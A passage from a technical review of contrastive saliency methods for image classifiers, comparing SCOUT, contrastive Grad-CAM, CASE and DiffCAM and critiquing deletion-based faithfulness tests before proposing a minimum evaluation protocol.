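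Wang and Vasconcelos compared SCOUT with Goyal and colleagues' method of swapping regions between images. They used CUB-200, photographs of 200 bird species with labelled body parts, and checked whether the parts each method marked differ between the two species. The second species, Q, was either chosen at random or predicted by a smaller network, which was more likely to give a similar species.

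| Network and choice of Q | Precision, Goyal and colleagues | Precision, SCOUT |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, random | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| VGG16, smaller network's prediction | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-50, random | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-50, smaller network's prediction | 0.57 | 0.60 |

SCOUT was also much faster, processing 26.5 images per second on VGG16 compared with 0.02. But the precision scores for random species are not impressive. Wang and Vasconcelos counted 80 per cent of all combinations of a body part and two species as different, so marking body parts at random should give a precision of about 0.8. The test also measures how well the maps match differences between the birds, which may not be the differences the network used.

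In a teaching experiment, people studied ten pairs of photographs to learn to distinguish two similar warblers. Beforehand, they had all answered "don't know". Afterwards, those shown the regions highlighted by SCOUT were right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for those shown the whole photographs and 60 per cent for those shown random regions. The maps clearly helped people learn the birds, but this does not show that the maps explain the network, because a map could mark useful differences that the network ignores.

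### Tests of weighted contrast

Wang and Wang tested weighted contrast by measuring how the networks' scores changed when they altered the image. In their first test, they used nine networks and the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, and shifted each pixel value slightly in the direction given by the sign of the map. Weighted contrast raised the target's probability and the network's accuracy more than the other maps did. The logit did not follow the same pattern.

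The second test used larger changes. Wang and Wang fine-tuned VGG-16 on CUB-200 and selected photographs for which the runner-up had a probability above 0.1. They kept only the regions that a map marked as positive, or only those it marked as negative, and blurred the rest. They then measured the relative probability of the top two classes:

relative probability of Q = exp(z(Q)) / [exp(z(P)) + exp(z(Q))]

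This share depends only on the margin. Three years later, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the test with their own code in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. The table gives the results for Grad-CAM and blur. "Ordinary" is the map of the logit, with its negative values kept, and "contrastive" is the weighted version.

| Class and regions kept | Ordinary, Wang and Wang | Contrastive, Wang and Wang | Ordinary, Eriksson and colleagues | Contrastive, Eriksson and colleagues |
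|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up, unchanged image | 0.290 | 0.290 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| Runner-up, positive regions | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Runner-up, negative regions | 0.418 | 0.137 | 0.402 | 0.199 |
| Top class, unchanged image | 0.710 | 0.710 | 0.712 | 0.712 |
| Top class, positive regions | 0.752 | 0.845 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Top class, negative regions | 0.440 | 0.248 | 0.428 | 0.271 |

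In the reproduction, keeping only the regions marked positive for the runner-up class raised that class's share from 0.288 to 0.461 with the ordinary map and to 0.759 with the contrastive map. The regions found by the contrastive map were therefore usually enough to make the model prefer the runner-up.

Keeping only the regions that the ordinary map marked as evidence against the runner-up should have lowered the runner-up's share, but it rose to 0.402. Blurring much of an image weakens the evidence for both classes, which probably moves their shares towards 0.5 whatever the map shows. It is therefore better to compare positive and negative regions. In the reproduction, the difference between them is 0.06 for the ordinary map and 0.56 for the contrastive one.

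The result does not depend much on the replacement value. Eriksson and colleagues again got about 0.47 for the ordinary map and 0.76 for the contrastive one when they replaced pixels with black or the average colour instead of blurring them. They also blurred the same number of pixels for both kinds of map, so that marking a larger area would not be an advantage.

### What failed to reproduce

Eriksson and colleagues reproduced Wang and Wang's numerical results well, but their maps had much larger negative areas than those in the original paper. Wang and Wang had said that ordinary maps have much larger positive areas than negative ones, but ordinary Grad-CAM showed the opposite in all the photographs that Eriksson and colleagues selected. Eriksson and colleagues suspect that the maps were displayed differently, but the original paper doesn't describe its display method in enough detail to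 check. The published pictures may therefore not reliably show how much evidence counts for or against a class.

They also had trouble repeating the first test. The original paper has an error in the equation that limits the pixel changes, and it gives the limit as 0.001, but Wang and Wang later told them the actual limit was 0.003. With the correct settings, they found the same pattern.

The method worked less well on other models. Both versions of Grad-CAM gave mostly meaningless maps for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. Contrastive maps based on the transformer's attention, which controls how information moves between patches, looked much better. Eriksson and colleagues judged these maps only by eye.

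Eriksson and colleagues object mainly to the tests. Weighted contrast maps the probability, and Wang and Wang judged it by changes in the probability, so they consider it obvious that it would do better on these tests than a map of the logit. Eriksson and colleagues are largely right, and the tests do not show that weighted contrast is more faithful in general. However, the relative probability is the right thing to measure for "why P rather than Q?", and it was not certain in advance that derivatives, which describe tiny changes, would correctly predict the effect of blurring large regions.

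The tests also exclude most ordinary predictions because they require a runner-up with a probability above 0.1. When Eriksson and colleagues used only photographs below that threshold, the runner-up's relative probability averaged about 0.01. Keeping the positive regions for the top class gave a relative probability of 0.981 with the ordinary map and 0.979 with the contrastive one. The contrastive map kept its advantage only for the negative regions, with 0.351 compared with 0.442 for the ordinary map.

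They suggest that the many unlikely classes in the weighted average largely cancel one another, leaving the ordinary map for P. They also found that gradients tend to be larger for classes with higher logits, perhaps three or four times as large for a dominant class. A map of the margin avoids the cancellation because it subtracts only Q, but P's larger gradient may still dominate it. Eriksson and colleagues propose scaling the maps before combining them. That would make Q more visible, but the result would no longer be a map of the margin, and some regions could change sign.

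### CASE and the overlap between classes

Williamson and colleagues test class sensitivity by comparing a method's maps for the two most probable classes, without changing the image. They take the 5 per cent of pixels with the highest values on each map and count how many appear in both sets. A method passes if a statistical test shows that the median overlap is below 50 per cent. They tested Grad-CAM, four related methods and their own CASE on 1,000 ImageNet photographs per network, keeping those the network classified correctly.

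| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| ScoreCAM | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| AblationCAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| LayerCAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| CASE | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Two random sets of pixels would overlap by only about 5 per cent, so even random maps would pass this test easily. A method that fails therefore has a serious weakness, but a pass is much weaker evidence. ScoreCAM passed on ResNet-50, although Williamson and colleagues note that its maps often look identical or blank. A pass also does not show how large the overlap was, since with so many photographs a median only slightly below 50 per cent could be enough.

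Earlier results for Grad-CAM seem to contradict these. Li, Bai and colleagues compared the maps for the most and least probable classes and found an average correlation of only 0.013, where 1 would mean identical maps. But these classes are very different, so they are easier to distinguish than the top two. Even in this easier test, guided backpropagation, another gradient method, had a correlation of 0.99, so its maps are almost useless for contrasting classes. Contrastive excitation backpropagation had a correlation of 0.226, which is worse than Grad-CAM's.

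The choice of layer also matters. All the methods passed on DenseNet when Williamson and colleagues used its last convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 channels are active for a typical class. Only CASE and ScoreCAM passed when they used a later layer, where nearly all channels are active. It is therefore misleading to call a method class-sensitive without naming the network and layer.

CASE takes the gradient g of the target's logit and the average gradient c of the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target. It then removes the part of g that points in the same direction as c:

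g′ = g − [(g · c) / |c|²] × c

Here g · c is the dot product of g and c, and |c| is the length of c. CASE multiplies g′ by the activations, sums over the channels and sets negative values to zero.

A small change in the direction of g′ raises the target's logit without changing the average logit of the three contrast classes. Using g′ is different from subtracting c outright. For the invented flamingo, with spoonbill as the only contrast class and activations of 1, the formula gives 0.64 for the body, 1.89 for the neck and −0.99 for the bill. The negative value becomes zero on the map. The neck is correctly the strongest region. The body supports both classes equally, but it still appears to favour flamingo. On the reversed map, it has a value of 0.86 and appears to favour spoonbill.

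Williamson and colleagues also removed the most important pixels and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. The average drop for CASE was 0.205 on ConvNeXt, 0.116 on DenseNet, 0.141 on ResNet-50 and 0.132 on VGG-19. On DenseNet and ResNet-50, no other method differed significantly from CASE. On VGG-19, LayerCAM (0.154) and ScoreCAM (0.147) did significantly better. Williamson and colleagues write that Grad-CAM++ did too, but the drop they report for it is 0.102, which is smaller than the drop for CASE.

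These results suggest that CASE makes maps more specific to a class with little loss on this measure. But the measure tracks only the predicted class, so it does not test whether the marked regions separate P from Q. Williamson and colleagues compared CASE only with non-contrastive methods, which they acknowledge limits their claims. They have not shown that their projection works better than backpropagating the margin, which is easier to interpret. Changing the number of contrast classes from one to ten made little difference.

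### Comparing an image with a reference group

The methods so far all explain a class score. *DiffCAM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes comparing the image's features with those of a group of real images. To ask "why not spoonbill?", a user would choose photographs of spoonbills as the reference group. In the first section's terms, this is closer to a contrast between objects than between two labels for the same object.

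For each image, DiffCAM averages every channel of the last convolutional layer over all locations, which gives a list of features. Let z be the list for the image in question, m the average list for the reference group, and S a matrix that describes how the features vary within that group. The channel weights are

w = S⁻¹ × (z − m)

and the map is the sum of w(k) × A(k) over all channels. A channel gets a large weight if its value is unusual for the group. If the features vary independently, a difference of 1 in a feature with a variance of 0.25 gets a weight of 4, while a difference of 2 in a feature with a variance of 4 gets only 0.5.

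Li, Zhao and colleagues explain DiffCAM with a model that predicts whether students pass a language test from their reading and writing scores. One student writes as well as those who pass but reads badly, and the model predicts a fail. A gradient highlights writing because the prediction is more sensitive to it, whereas DiffCAM highlights reading because that is where the student differs from those who pass.

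This is a fair criticism of using gradients alone, and the answer may be more useful to the student. But DiffCAM never uses the classifier's output, so its map shows how the image differs from the group in the network's features, not which differences affected the decision. For example, if the features also recorded the student's handwriting and the classifier ignored it, unusual handwriting could still get a large weight. Because DiffCAM doesn't need the classifier's output, it also works with networks that have no classes.

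It also cannot mark a missing feature. If a channel detects spoon-shaped bills, its value for a photograph of a flamingo will be unusually low compared with the reference group. But the channel will be nearly zero everywhere in the photograph, so weighting it highlights nothing.

Comparing a misclassified image with others from its true class can help to investigate the mistake. When a network misread handwritten zeros, mostly as sixes, DiffCAM compared each with other zeros and highlighted breaks in the loop and extra strokes. These features may well have caused the errors, but confirming this would require removing them and running the network again.

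On ImageNet, DiffCAM located objects about as well as the best of four other methods. With ResNet-50, its maps overlapped the labelled objects by 0.534 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.535 for LayerCAM. DiffCAM was also competitive when Li, Zhao and colleagues removed the highlighted pixels from 1,000 photographs. Neither test involved a chosen alternative class.

### Small changes and large removals

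A perturbation map and a gradient map of the same margin can disagree because the perturbation map measures the effect of removing whole regions, while the gradient map measures the effect of tiny changes to the input.

The difference is greatest when part of the network is saturated, meaning its response has levelled off. Suppose a unit's response to a bill rises with the bill's width up to 3 centimetres and then stays constant. For a bill 5 centimetres wide, a tiny change in width has no effect, so the gradient is zero, but covering the bill removes the whole response. Explaining the margin prevents saturation in the softmax, but not inside the network. Integrated gradients reduces the problem because its path can include images in which the unit's response has not levelled off. Removing regions one at a time does not always solve it. Occlusion misses both wings in the earlier example of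 a bird that a network can recognise from either wing, and the gradient may miss them too.

For Grad-CAM on networks like ResNet-50, the distinction partly disappears. The steps after their last convolutional layer are linear, as noted for CCE, so the signed map of the margin gives exactly the effect of setting the features at each location to zero. But the features at each location depend on a large area of the photograph, so covering the pixels beneath it is not the same as removing its features. VGG16 has several more layers after its convolutional ones, so its map only approximates the effect of setting the features to zero.

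Removing large parts of an image again produces unnatural masked images. In an example from Li, Bai and colleagues, restoring a few more pixels to a photograph of an aeroplane raised the probability from almost zero to nearly one. Computing a gradient requires no mask, but the gradient may describe the model's response to changes too small to see.

The table compares four methods for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, using the settings described in earlier sections for occlusion and RISE.

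| | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | Occlusion | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change measured | Tiny, in pixel values | Tiny, in late features | One patch removed | About half the image hidden |
| Access needed | Gradients | Gradients and one layer's output | Scores only | Scores only |
| Work for the first contrast | One forward and one backward pass | One forward and one backward pass | 441 runs | 4,000 to 8,000 runs |
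| Work for another Q | One backward pass | One backward pass | No new runs | No new runs |
| Detail | Single pixels, often noisy | 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells | Patches of 64 by 64 pixels, overlapping | Randomly shifted 7 by 7 grids |

The choice between gradient and perturbation methods often depends on how much access a user has to the model. With full access, gradient methods are much faster, and Wang and Wang report that perturbation methods can take up to 20 seconds per image. The difference in speed shrinks when a user wants maps for many alternative classes.

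Gradient-based and perturbation methods both have difficulty showing fine detail. On ResNet-50, each Grad-CAM cell corresponds to 32 by 32 pixels, so a flamingo's bill and the water behind it may share a cell. The cells in VGG16's last convolutional layer are half as wide. The input gradient has a separate value for every pixel, but Li, Bai and colleagues found such maps noisy and hard to read, while RISE often marked scattered parts of the background as important.

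## Testing whether contrastive maps are faithful

When a perturbation map and a gradient map disagree, nobody can tell by looking which is right. Researchers usually test a map by removing the parts of the image it marks and running the model again. Most of these tests track only the score for the predicted class P, so a map can do well on them without explaining why the model preferred P to the alternative class Q.

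### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test has four steps:

1. Use the map to rank the pixels or patches of the image from most to least important.
2. Put a replacement value in place of the most important ones, for example 5 per cent of the image, and run the model.
3. Record the score for the class, replace the next 5 per cent, and continue until nothing of the image is left.
4. Plot the score against the share removed and calculate the area under the curve.

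Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, write the area as an integral, where θ is the share of the image removed:

deletion score = ∫ from 0 to 1 of p(class | image without its most important share θ) dθ

A low value is good because the score should fall quickly if the map ranks the pixels correctly. The insertion test starts from an empty image, or from a heavily blurred one as in *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (2022), and restores the most important pixels first, so a high value is good.

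In the three-region example, regions a, b and c have effects of +2, +1 and 0 on P's logit. A deletion test with a map of P's logit removes them in that order, and the logit goes from 3 to 1, 0 and 0. The area under the curve is 0.83. A map of the margin ranks b above a, so the logit goes from 3 to 2, 0 and 0, and the area is 1.17. The map of P's logit gets the better (lower) score and better answers "why P?". But b is the main reason P is ahead of Q, because a also raises Q's logit.

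Most researchers record P's probability instead of its logit, so Q affects the test indirectly. Removing b lowers P's probability from 0.71 to 0.36, while removing a lowers it only to 0.42, so the map of the margin now scores better. If P and Q kept almost all of the probability at every step, the test would practically be a test of the margin.

However, masking a region can also raise the logit of a third class. Suppose the image had a fourth region, d, and masking it raised R's logit from 0 to 5 and left the other logits unchanged. P's probability would fall from 0.71 to 0.11, while the margin between P and Q stayed at 1. A map would score higher on the test for ranking d first, although d has no influence on the choice between P and Q.

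### Recording the scores of both classes

The contrastive version of the test removes the regions that a map marks as favouring P over Q and records both logits at each step. The table shows the first step for three maps of the three-region image. The last row gives the average result of removing a region at random.

| Map | First region removed | P's logit | Q's logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
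| Unchanged image | None | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| P's logit | a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Margin, P over Q | b | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Margin, Q over P | c | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Random order | a, b or c | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

Removing a lowers P's logit the most, but only removing b raises Q's logit above P's. The separate logits also show that a is evidence for both classes, while b is evidence for P and against Q.

A falling margin is not enough to show that a map is right, because removing almost any part of the image tends to lower it. P leads in the original image by definition, and no class usually has a clear lead in a badly damaged one. The test therefore needs a second curve, for the regions that the map marks as favouring Q. Removing them should raise the margin, which general damage is much less likely to do. In the example, removing c raises the margin from 1 to 2.5.

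After one step, the difference between the two curves is 2.5 − (−0.5) = 3 for the map of the margin. It is 2.5 for the map of P's logit, where the other curve starts by removing c, the lowest-ranked region, and zero on average for a random order. Each curve should stop when the program has removed all the regions with the relevant sign. After that, the program would be removing evidence for the other class, and every map ends with the same empty image.

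Even researchers who develop contrastive methods often record only one class's score, as Williamson and colleagues did for CASE and Wang and colleagues for CCE.

### Four metrics for different questions

Elisha and colleagues propose separate tests for different kinds of question. They classify questions by reference frame, either pointwise ("why husky?") or contrastive ("why husky and not Shih-tzu?"), and by granularity, either a single class or a group ("why dog?").

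Their tests black out the top 10 per cent of pixels on a map, then 20 per cent, and so on up to 90 per cent. Let p(c) be the probability of class c for the original image, p′(c) its probability for the masked image, and G(c) the group to which c belongs. Each metric is the area under the curve of one quantity:

- Contrastive Contrastivity Score (CCS), for one class against another: p′(P) − p′(Q)
- Class Group Contrastivity (CGC), for a class against the rest of its group: ½ × {[p(P) − p′(P)] + mean over the other classes k in G(P) of [p′(k) − p(k)]}
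- Pointwise Group Score (PGS), for a group alone: mean over k in G(P) of [p(k) − p′(k)]
- Contrastive Group Score (CGS), for one group against another: ½ × {mean over k in G(P) of [p(k) − p′(k)] + mean over j in G(Q) of [p′(j) − p(j)]}

Higher scores are better on all four. The formula for CCS does not match its description. Elisha and colleagues call the predicted class A and the alternative B, and give the example "Why sports car and not convertible?", but the map in the formula explains why the model would predict B over A. In our terms, CCS removes the regions that favour Q over P and gives a high score if P is then far ahead.

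In the three-region example, this means removing c, which raises p(P) − p(Q) from 0.45 to 0.81. The paper's appendix, however, builds its contrastive map from the score for A minus the score for B. A test with that map would remove b first and the difference would fall to −0.23, so the better map would get the lower score. The code may handle this correctly, but the printed formula tests only the second curve described above, for evidence in favour of Q.

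CCS also uses a difference between probabilities rather than the margin. Elisha and colleagues prefer this to the contrastive deletion measure of Xie and colleagues, which multiplies probabilities and can penalise a good map if Q was unlikely from the start. But if Q's probability stays near 0.001, CCS is almost the same as P's probability, so the test is no longer contrastive.

Elisha and colleagues experimented on four networks (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and two sizes of vision transformer), using photographs from ImageNet, COCO and PASCAL VOC. They tested five methods on the convolutional networks and five on the transformers. Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA), which members of their team developed, was in both sets. For Q, they took the second-highest class from P's own group, which largely avoids contrasts between two different objects.

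The table shows their results for ResNet-50 on PASCAL VOC. Lower scores are better for deletion.

| Method | Deletion | CCS | CGC | PGS | CGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 11.35 | 25.45 | 5.23 | 46.48 | 36.35 |
| Grad-CAM | 14.62 | 22.79 | 4.65 | 42.14 | 32.97 |
| Score-CAM | 14.45 | 22.16 | 4.39 | 40.12 | 32.03 |
| GradientSHAP | 20.12 | 16.38 | 3.41 | 32.27 | 27.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 18.33 | 13.76 | 2.79 | 27.59 | 23.22 |

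Score-CAM is the only one of the ten that works by perturbation. It masks the image with the network's activation maps and measures how each mask affects the class score. In all six combinations of convolutional network and dataset, it did slightly better than Grad-CAM on deletion (by 0.14 to 0.56 points) and slightly worse on CCS (by 0.27 to 0.63). The order of GradientSHAP and integrated gradients also reverses between the two metrics. A good deletion score therefore does not guarantee a good contrastive score.

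This is weak evidence about perturbation and gradient methods in general. The experiments did not include occlusion, RISE or LIME. Elisha and colleagues used Wang and Wang's contrastive version of Grad-CAM but adapted Score-CAM themselves, so the difference on CCS could come from the adaptations. They also did not test random maps, so we cannot tell whether a CCS of 13.76 is better than chance.

The high PGS and CGS scores do not show that explaining a group is easier than explaining a class, as Elisha and colleagues conclude. Every group has at least five classes, whose probabilities add up to at most 1, so the average fall in probability per class cannot exceed 0.2. On a scale from 0 to 100, neither PGS nor CGS could be higher than 20, but every score in the table is above 20. The PGS and CGS scores must use a different scale or formula, so comparing them with CCS means little. The rankings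 within each column may still be sound.

IIA ranked only third on CDROP, another contrastive measure by Xie and colleagues. Elisha and colleagues take this as a sign that CDROP is flawed, partly because IIA's maps look focused and contrastive. But a faithfulness test should not rely on how a map looks.

### Masked images unlike the training data

All these tests assume that the model's response to a masked image shows what the missing part contributed. Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, give examples in which this assumption fails. In one, a program searched a photograph of an ibex for a minimal set of pixels sufficient for the network to predict "ibex". It repeated the search with four different replacement values for the hidden pixels. The network predicted "ibex" for all four results, although none showed any part of the animal.

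A contrastive test has another weakness, because the replacement can affect P and Q differently. If a black patch over the flamingo's neck raises the spoonbill logit, the test will count the rise as evidence that the neck favoured flamingo.

Chanchal and colleagues avoid replacement values by switching off parts of the network instead of changing the image. Their method for convolutional networks works like this:

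1. Pass the mask through the network together with the image.
2. After a convolutional layer, calculate for each activation what share of its inputs was visible.
3. Set the activation to zero if this share is not above a threshold.
4. Update the mask and repeat the process in later layers.

Switching off activations leaves the network's output unchanged when nothing is masked. To compare this method with ordinary masking, Chanchal and colleagues pasted each minimal set of pixels onto 100 plain backgrounds and counted how often the network still predicted the original class. They used three networks and 150 photographs from each of three collections. In most cases, the network predicted the original class more often from pixels found by switching off activations than from pixels found by masking. No single replacement value was best in every case.

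The improvement is useful but limited. Even among sets of pixels that had given at least 90 per cent of the original confidence, only about 20 per cent kept the original class when the backgrounds were real photographs of other classes. Activations at the edge of a mask combine visible and hidden pixels, so some hidden information leaks through. Large areas of zeros may also be unusual inputs for the later layers. The method needs access to the network's internals, and the current version works only for convolutional networks.

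Chanchal and colleagues did not test contrasts, but the modified network still returns a logit for every class. A researcher could therefore use it to remove regions in a contrastive test and compare the result with the result from ordinary masking. If the two agreed, it would be less likely that the replacement value caused the change in the margin.

### The breast MRI study

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) studied how the method of removing patches affects the results. They trained a vision transformer to classify breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and tested seven saliency methods based on gradients or attention. The classifier was right for 57 per cent of the 116 test scans.

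They removed patches in four ways. Three replaced the patch with an extremely dark value ("black"), an extremely bright one ("white") or the lowest intensity in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, prevents the transformer from using the patch, so it needs no replacement value. The table gives the deletion scores for three of the methods and for a random order.

| Map | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
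|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, no method was clearly better than a random order, and HiResCAM was slightly worse. All these scores were close to one third, which is the average that three classes would get if the network gave the same output for every scan. A few black patches therefore probably disrupted the network wherever they were placed. With attention masking, the best methods scored 0.336 and the random order 0.512.

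Poolpol and colleagues write that methods perform much like random masking when a fixed intensity replaces the patches. Their results show this only for black patches. With white patches, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were clearly better than random. Which of the two ranked higher depended on the replacement, but their confidence intervals overlap in every column, so the change in ranking may be chance, while the difference from random masking is better supported.

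Elisha and colleagues, by contrast, report similar results with black, blur and other replacements, but do not give the figures. The choice of replacement may matter less for ordinary photographs, or it may have changed the difference between a method and a random order without changing the ranking of the methods.

Poolpol and colleagues also compared maps for one class with maps averaged over all three classes. The table gives their results with attention masking.

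| Method | Deletion, one class | Deletion, averaged | Insertion, one class | Insertion, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 | 0.637 | 0.528 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 | 0.621 | 0.537 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 | 0.583 | 0.568 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 | 0.525 | 0.539 |
| GMAR | 0.445 | 0.444 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Random order | 0.512 | 0.512 | 0.505 | 0.505 |

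Averaging made Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout much worse, so their good scores depended on information about the class. It made almost no difference to GMAR. HiResCAM and Grad-SAM changed only a little, yet both beat the random order on deletion. They seem to find areas that matter to the network without showing much about which class those areas support, so their maps would be of little use for explaining a contrast.

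Some of Grad-CAM's loss in this comparison may arise because the averaged maps used absolute gradients, whereas the class maps set negative values to zero. The paper also gives two different deletion scores for GMAR with attention masking, 0.412 in one table and 0.445 in another. Still, the comparison is easy to repeat, and it can show that a map lacks class information when an ordinary deletion score would not.

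### Random and mismatched maps

The random order in the MRI study shows why a test needs a reference point. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) describes a similar check with 16 maps and 15 combinations of network and dataset. One map had the same value everywhere, so it contained no information about which pixels mattered. It should have come last in every combination, but it did so in only 2 on the deletion test, compared with 11 on the insertion test and 12 on an insertion test with blur.

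But randomly chosen pixels are a weak reference. Most saliency maps mark a few large areas, often near the centre of the image where the object usually is, while random pixels are scattered everywhere. Grabska-Barwińska (2020) points out in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* that removing scattered pixels creates fine patterns that tend to ruin a network's performance wherever the pixels are.

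The paper's solution is to compare the map with maps that the same method made for other images. These have a similar smoothness and range of values but have nothing to do with the image in question. The program removes pixels, starting with the least important, until the prediction changes. It then records how much of the image it has removed:

e = 1 − |masked image| / |original image|

where |image| is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. A good map allows the program to remove a lot before the prediction changes, and the measure of its quality is e for the right map minus e for a map of another image. Grabska-Barwińska recommends comparing methods image by image, because e depends strongly on the size of the object.

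This reference would also reveal a fault that Qiu and colleagues found in RISE. In about 7.4 per cent of cases, the map closely matched the average of all the masks (correlation above 0.8). This happened mostly when the target filled the image, so the score hardly changed from mask to mask. Such a map would do no better than one from another image with the same fault.

For a contrast, the program could start by removing the regions that favour P and stop when Q overtakes P. In the three-region example, removing b is enough, while removing a only produces a tie. A map for the same image but a different alternative would be an even stricter reference. The map for "why P rather than R?" ranks a first, because a adds 2 to P's logit and nothing to R's. If a map for Q does no better than this one at changing the margin between P and Q, it contains little information specific to Q.

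### Maps tested by the operation that made them

Perturbation maps have an advantage in tests that remove pixels. If occlusion and a deletion test both use grey squares of the same size, the first step of the test repeats occlusion's measurement, so occlusion is guaranteed to find the best first square. If the network responds to the grey squares themselves, that response will appear in both the map and the test. DECAF's fragility scores also depended heavily on the method used to hide the image.

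Learned methods can have the same advantage. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to produce rankings that do well on insertion and deletion. To check that the good results do not simply reflect this training, the paper adds other measures, including ROAD, which replaces removed pixels with noisy estimates based on the surrounding ones. ROAD is only partly independent because it still removes pixels, but the method was not trained with this kind of replacement.

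Qiu and colleagues' work shows how a shared assumption can decide a comparison. They give each masked image an inlier score between 0, for a completely grey image, and 1, for the original. The score reflects how closely the image resembles a known class. They multiply the class probability by this score both in an improved version of RISE, called RISE+, and in a corrected deletion test, called Deletion+. For ResNet50 on PASCAL VOC, the results were as follows, with lower scores being better:

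| Test | RISE | RISE+ |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.187 | 0.212 |
| Deletion+ | 0.120 | 0.083 |

RISE does better on the ordinary test, and RISE+ does better on the corrected one. Qiu and colleagues take this as support for their correction, but it could also mean that a method does better when the test uses the same inlier score as the method. In a contrastive test, the correction would not change the margin, because it multiplies P's and Q's probabilities by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio.

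Another test, ROAR, removes the marked pixels from the training images and retrains the network. This makes masked images familiar to the network, but the retrained network is not the one the map explains. According to the review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), the rankings from ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion usually disagree. A good result on one of them is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness unless there is a reason to prefer that test for the question being studied.

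Some recent papers handle these choices better. *MambaLIFT* (2026) chooses the method's settings on one set of images and tests them on 1,000 others. It specifies the average colour in advance as the main replacement, then repeats the test with blur on the same maps. It removes pixels from most to least important and in the opposite order, and uses the difference between the areas under the two curves. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) also tests both orders, and fills in the removed pixels using ROAD's method. But both papers rank pixels for a single target score, and *MambaLIFT* uses absolute values, so reversing all the signs in a map would not change its test result.

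### Randomising the network's parameters

Another kind of test changes the network instead of the image. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) introduced a test that replaces one layer's parameters with random values, computes a new map and compares it with the original, then restores the layer and repeats the process with the next. If the map stays the same, the method cannot be using what the network learned in that layer. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (Sriram and Conati, 2023) therefore treats sensitivity to the parameters as a necessary condition for faithfulness.

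In the original experiments, plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the lower layers. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result because its maps still showed the object's outline after randomisation but were numerically quite different from the original maps.

Adebayo and colleagues set no threshold for how much a map has to change. Sriram and Conati count a method as sensitive if the structural similarity index, on which 1 means identical, falls below 0.99, because people perceive images above that value as practically the same. This threshold is very easy to meet. LIME's maps, for example, can differ between two runs on an unchanged network, so LIME might pass because of random noise alone. The similarity after randomisation should be clearly lower than the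 similarity between repeated runs.

Passing the test does not show that a map is right. A program that drew a new random map every time would pass easily. A contrastive method that confused P and Q would also pass, because its maps would change just as much as the correct ones.

For a contrastive map of the logits, a more specific version of the test would randomise only the final layer's weights for Q. The map for P's logit should stay the same, while the maps for Q's logit and the margin should change. If the margin map barely changes, the method probably explains only P. Passing is still only a necessary condition for faithfulness, but the test covers weights that do not affect an ordinary map for P.

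### A minimum protocol

These findings suggest the following minimum for testing a contrastive map:

1. Choose Q, the score and the replacement values before seeing the results, and tune the method on other images. Q should be a plausible label for the same object, and it should stay fixed throughout the test.
2. Remove the regions that favour P over Q, starting with the strongest. In a separate run, remove those that favour Q over P. Use the same number of pixels for every method.
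3. Record both logits, or at least the margin, at each step.
4. Use at least two ways of removing regions, including one that played no part in making the map. If the network allows it, one of them should switch off activations or attention.
5. Compare the results with random patches of the same size, the method's maps for other images, its ordinary map for P and its map for a different alternative. Make these comparisons image by image.
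6. Randomise the network's parameters and check that the map changes by more than it does between repeated runs.

A map passes if removing the first group of regions lowers the margin and removing the second group raises it. Both changes must be larger than those the reference maps produce, and this must hold for every removal method. Researchers should also report the results for the early steps separately, as Poolpol and colleagues do for the first 30 per cent of removals, because the images become less natural as more regions are removed.

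Eriksson and colleagues repeated Wang and Wang's blurring test in a way that already meets several of these conditions. The main thing they left out was a reference map unrelated to the image.

Testing a map in steps of 5 per cent up to 30 per cent of the image, in two directions and with two ways of removing regions, takes 24 runs. Testing ten reference maps as well brings the total to 264 runs per image. This adds little to the thousands of runs that RISE needs, but it is far more computation than the single backward pass that produces a gradient map.
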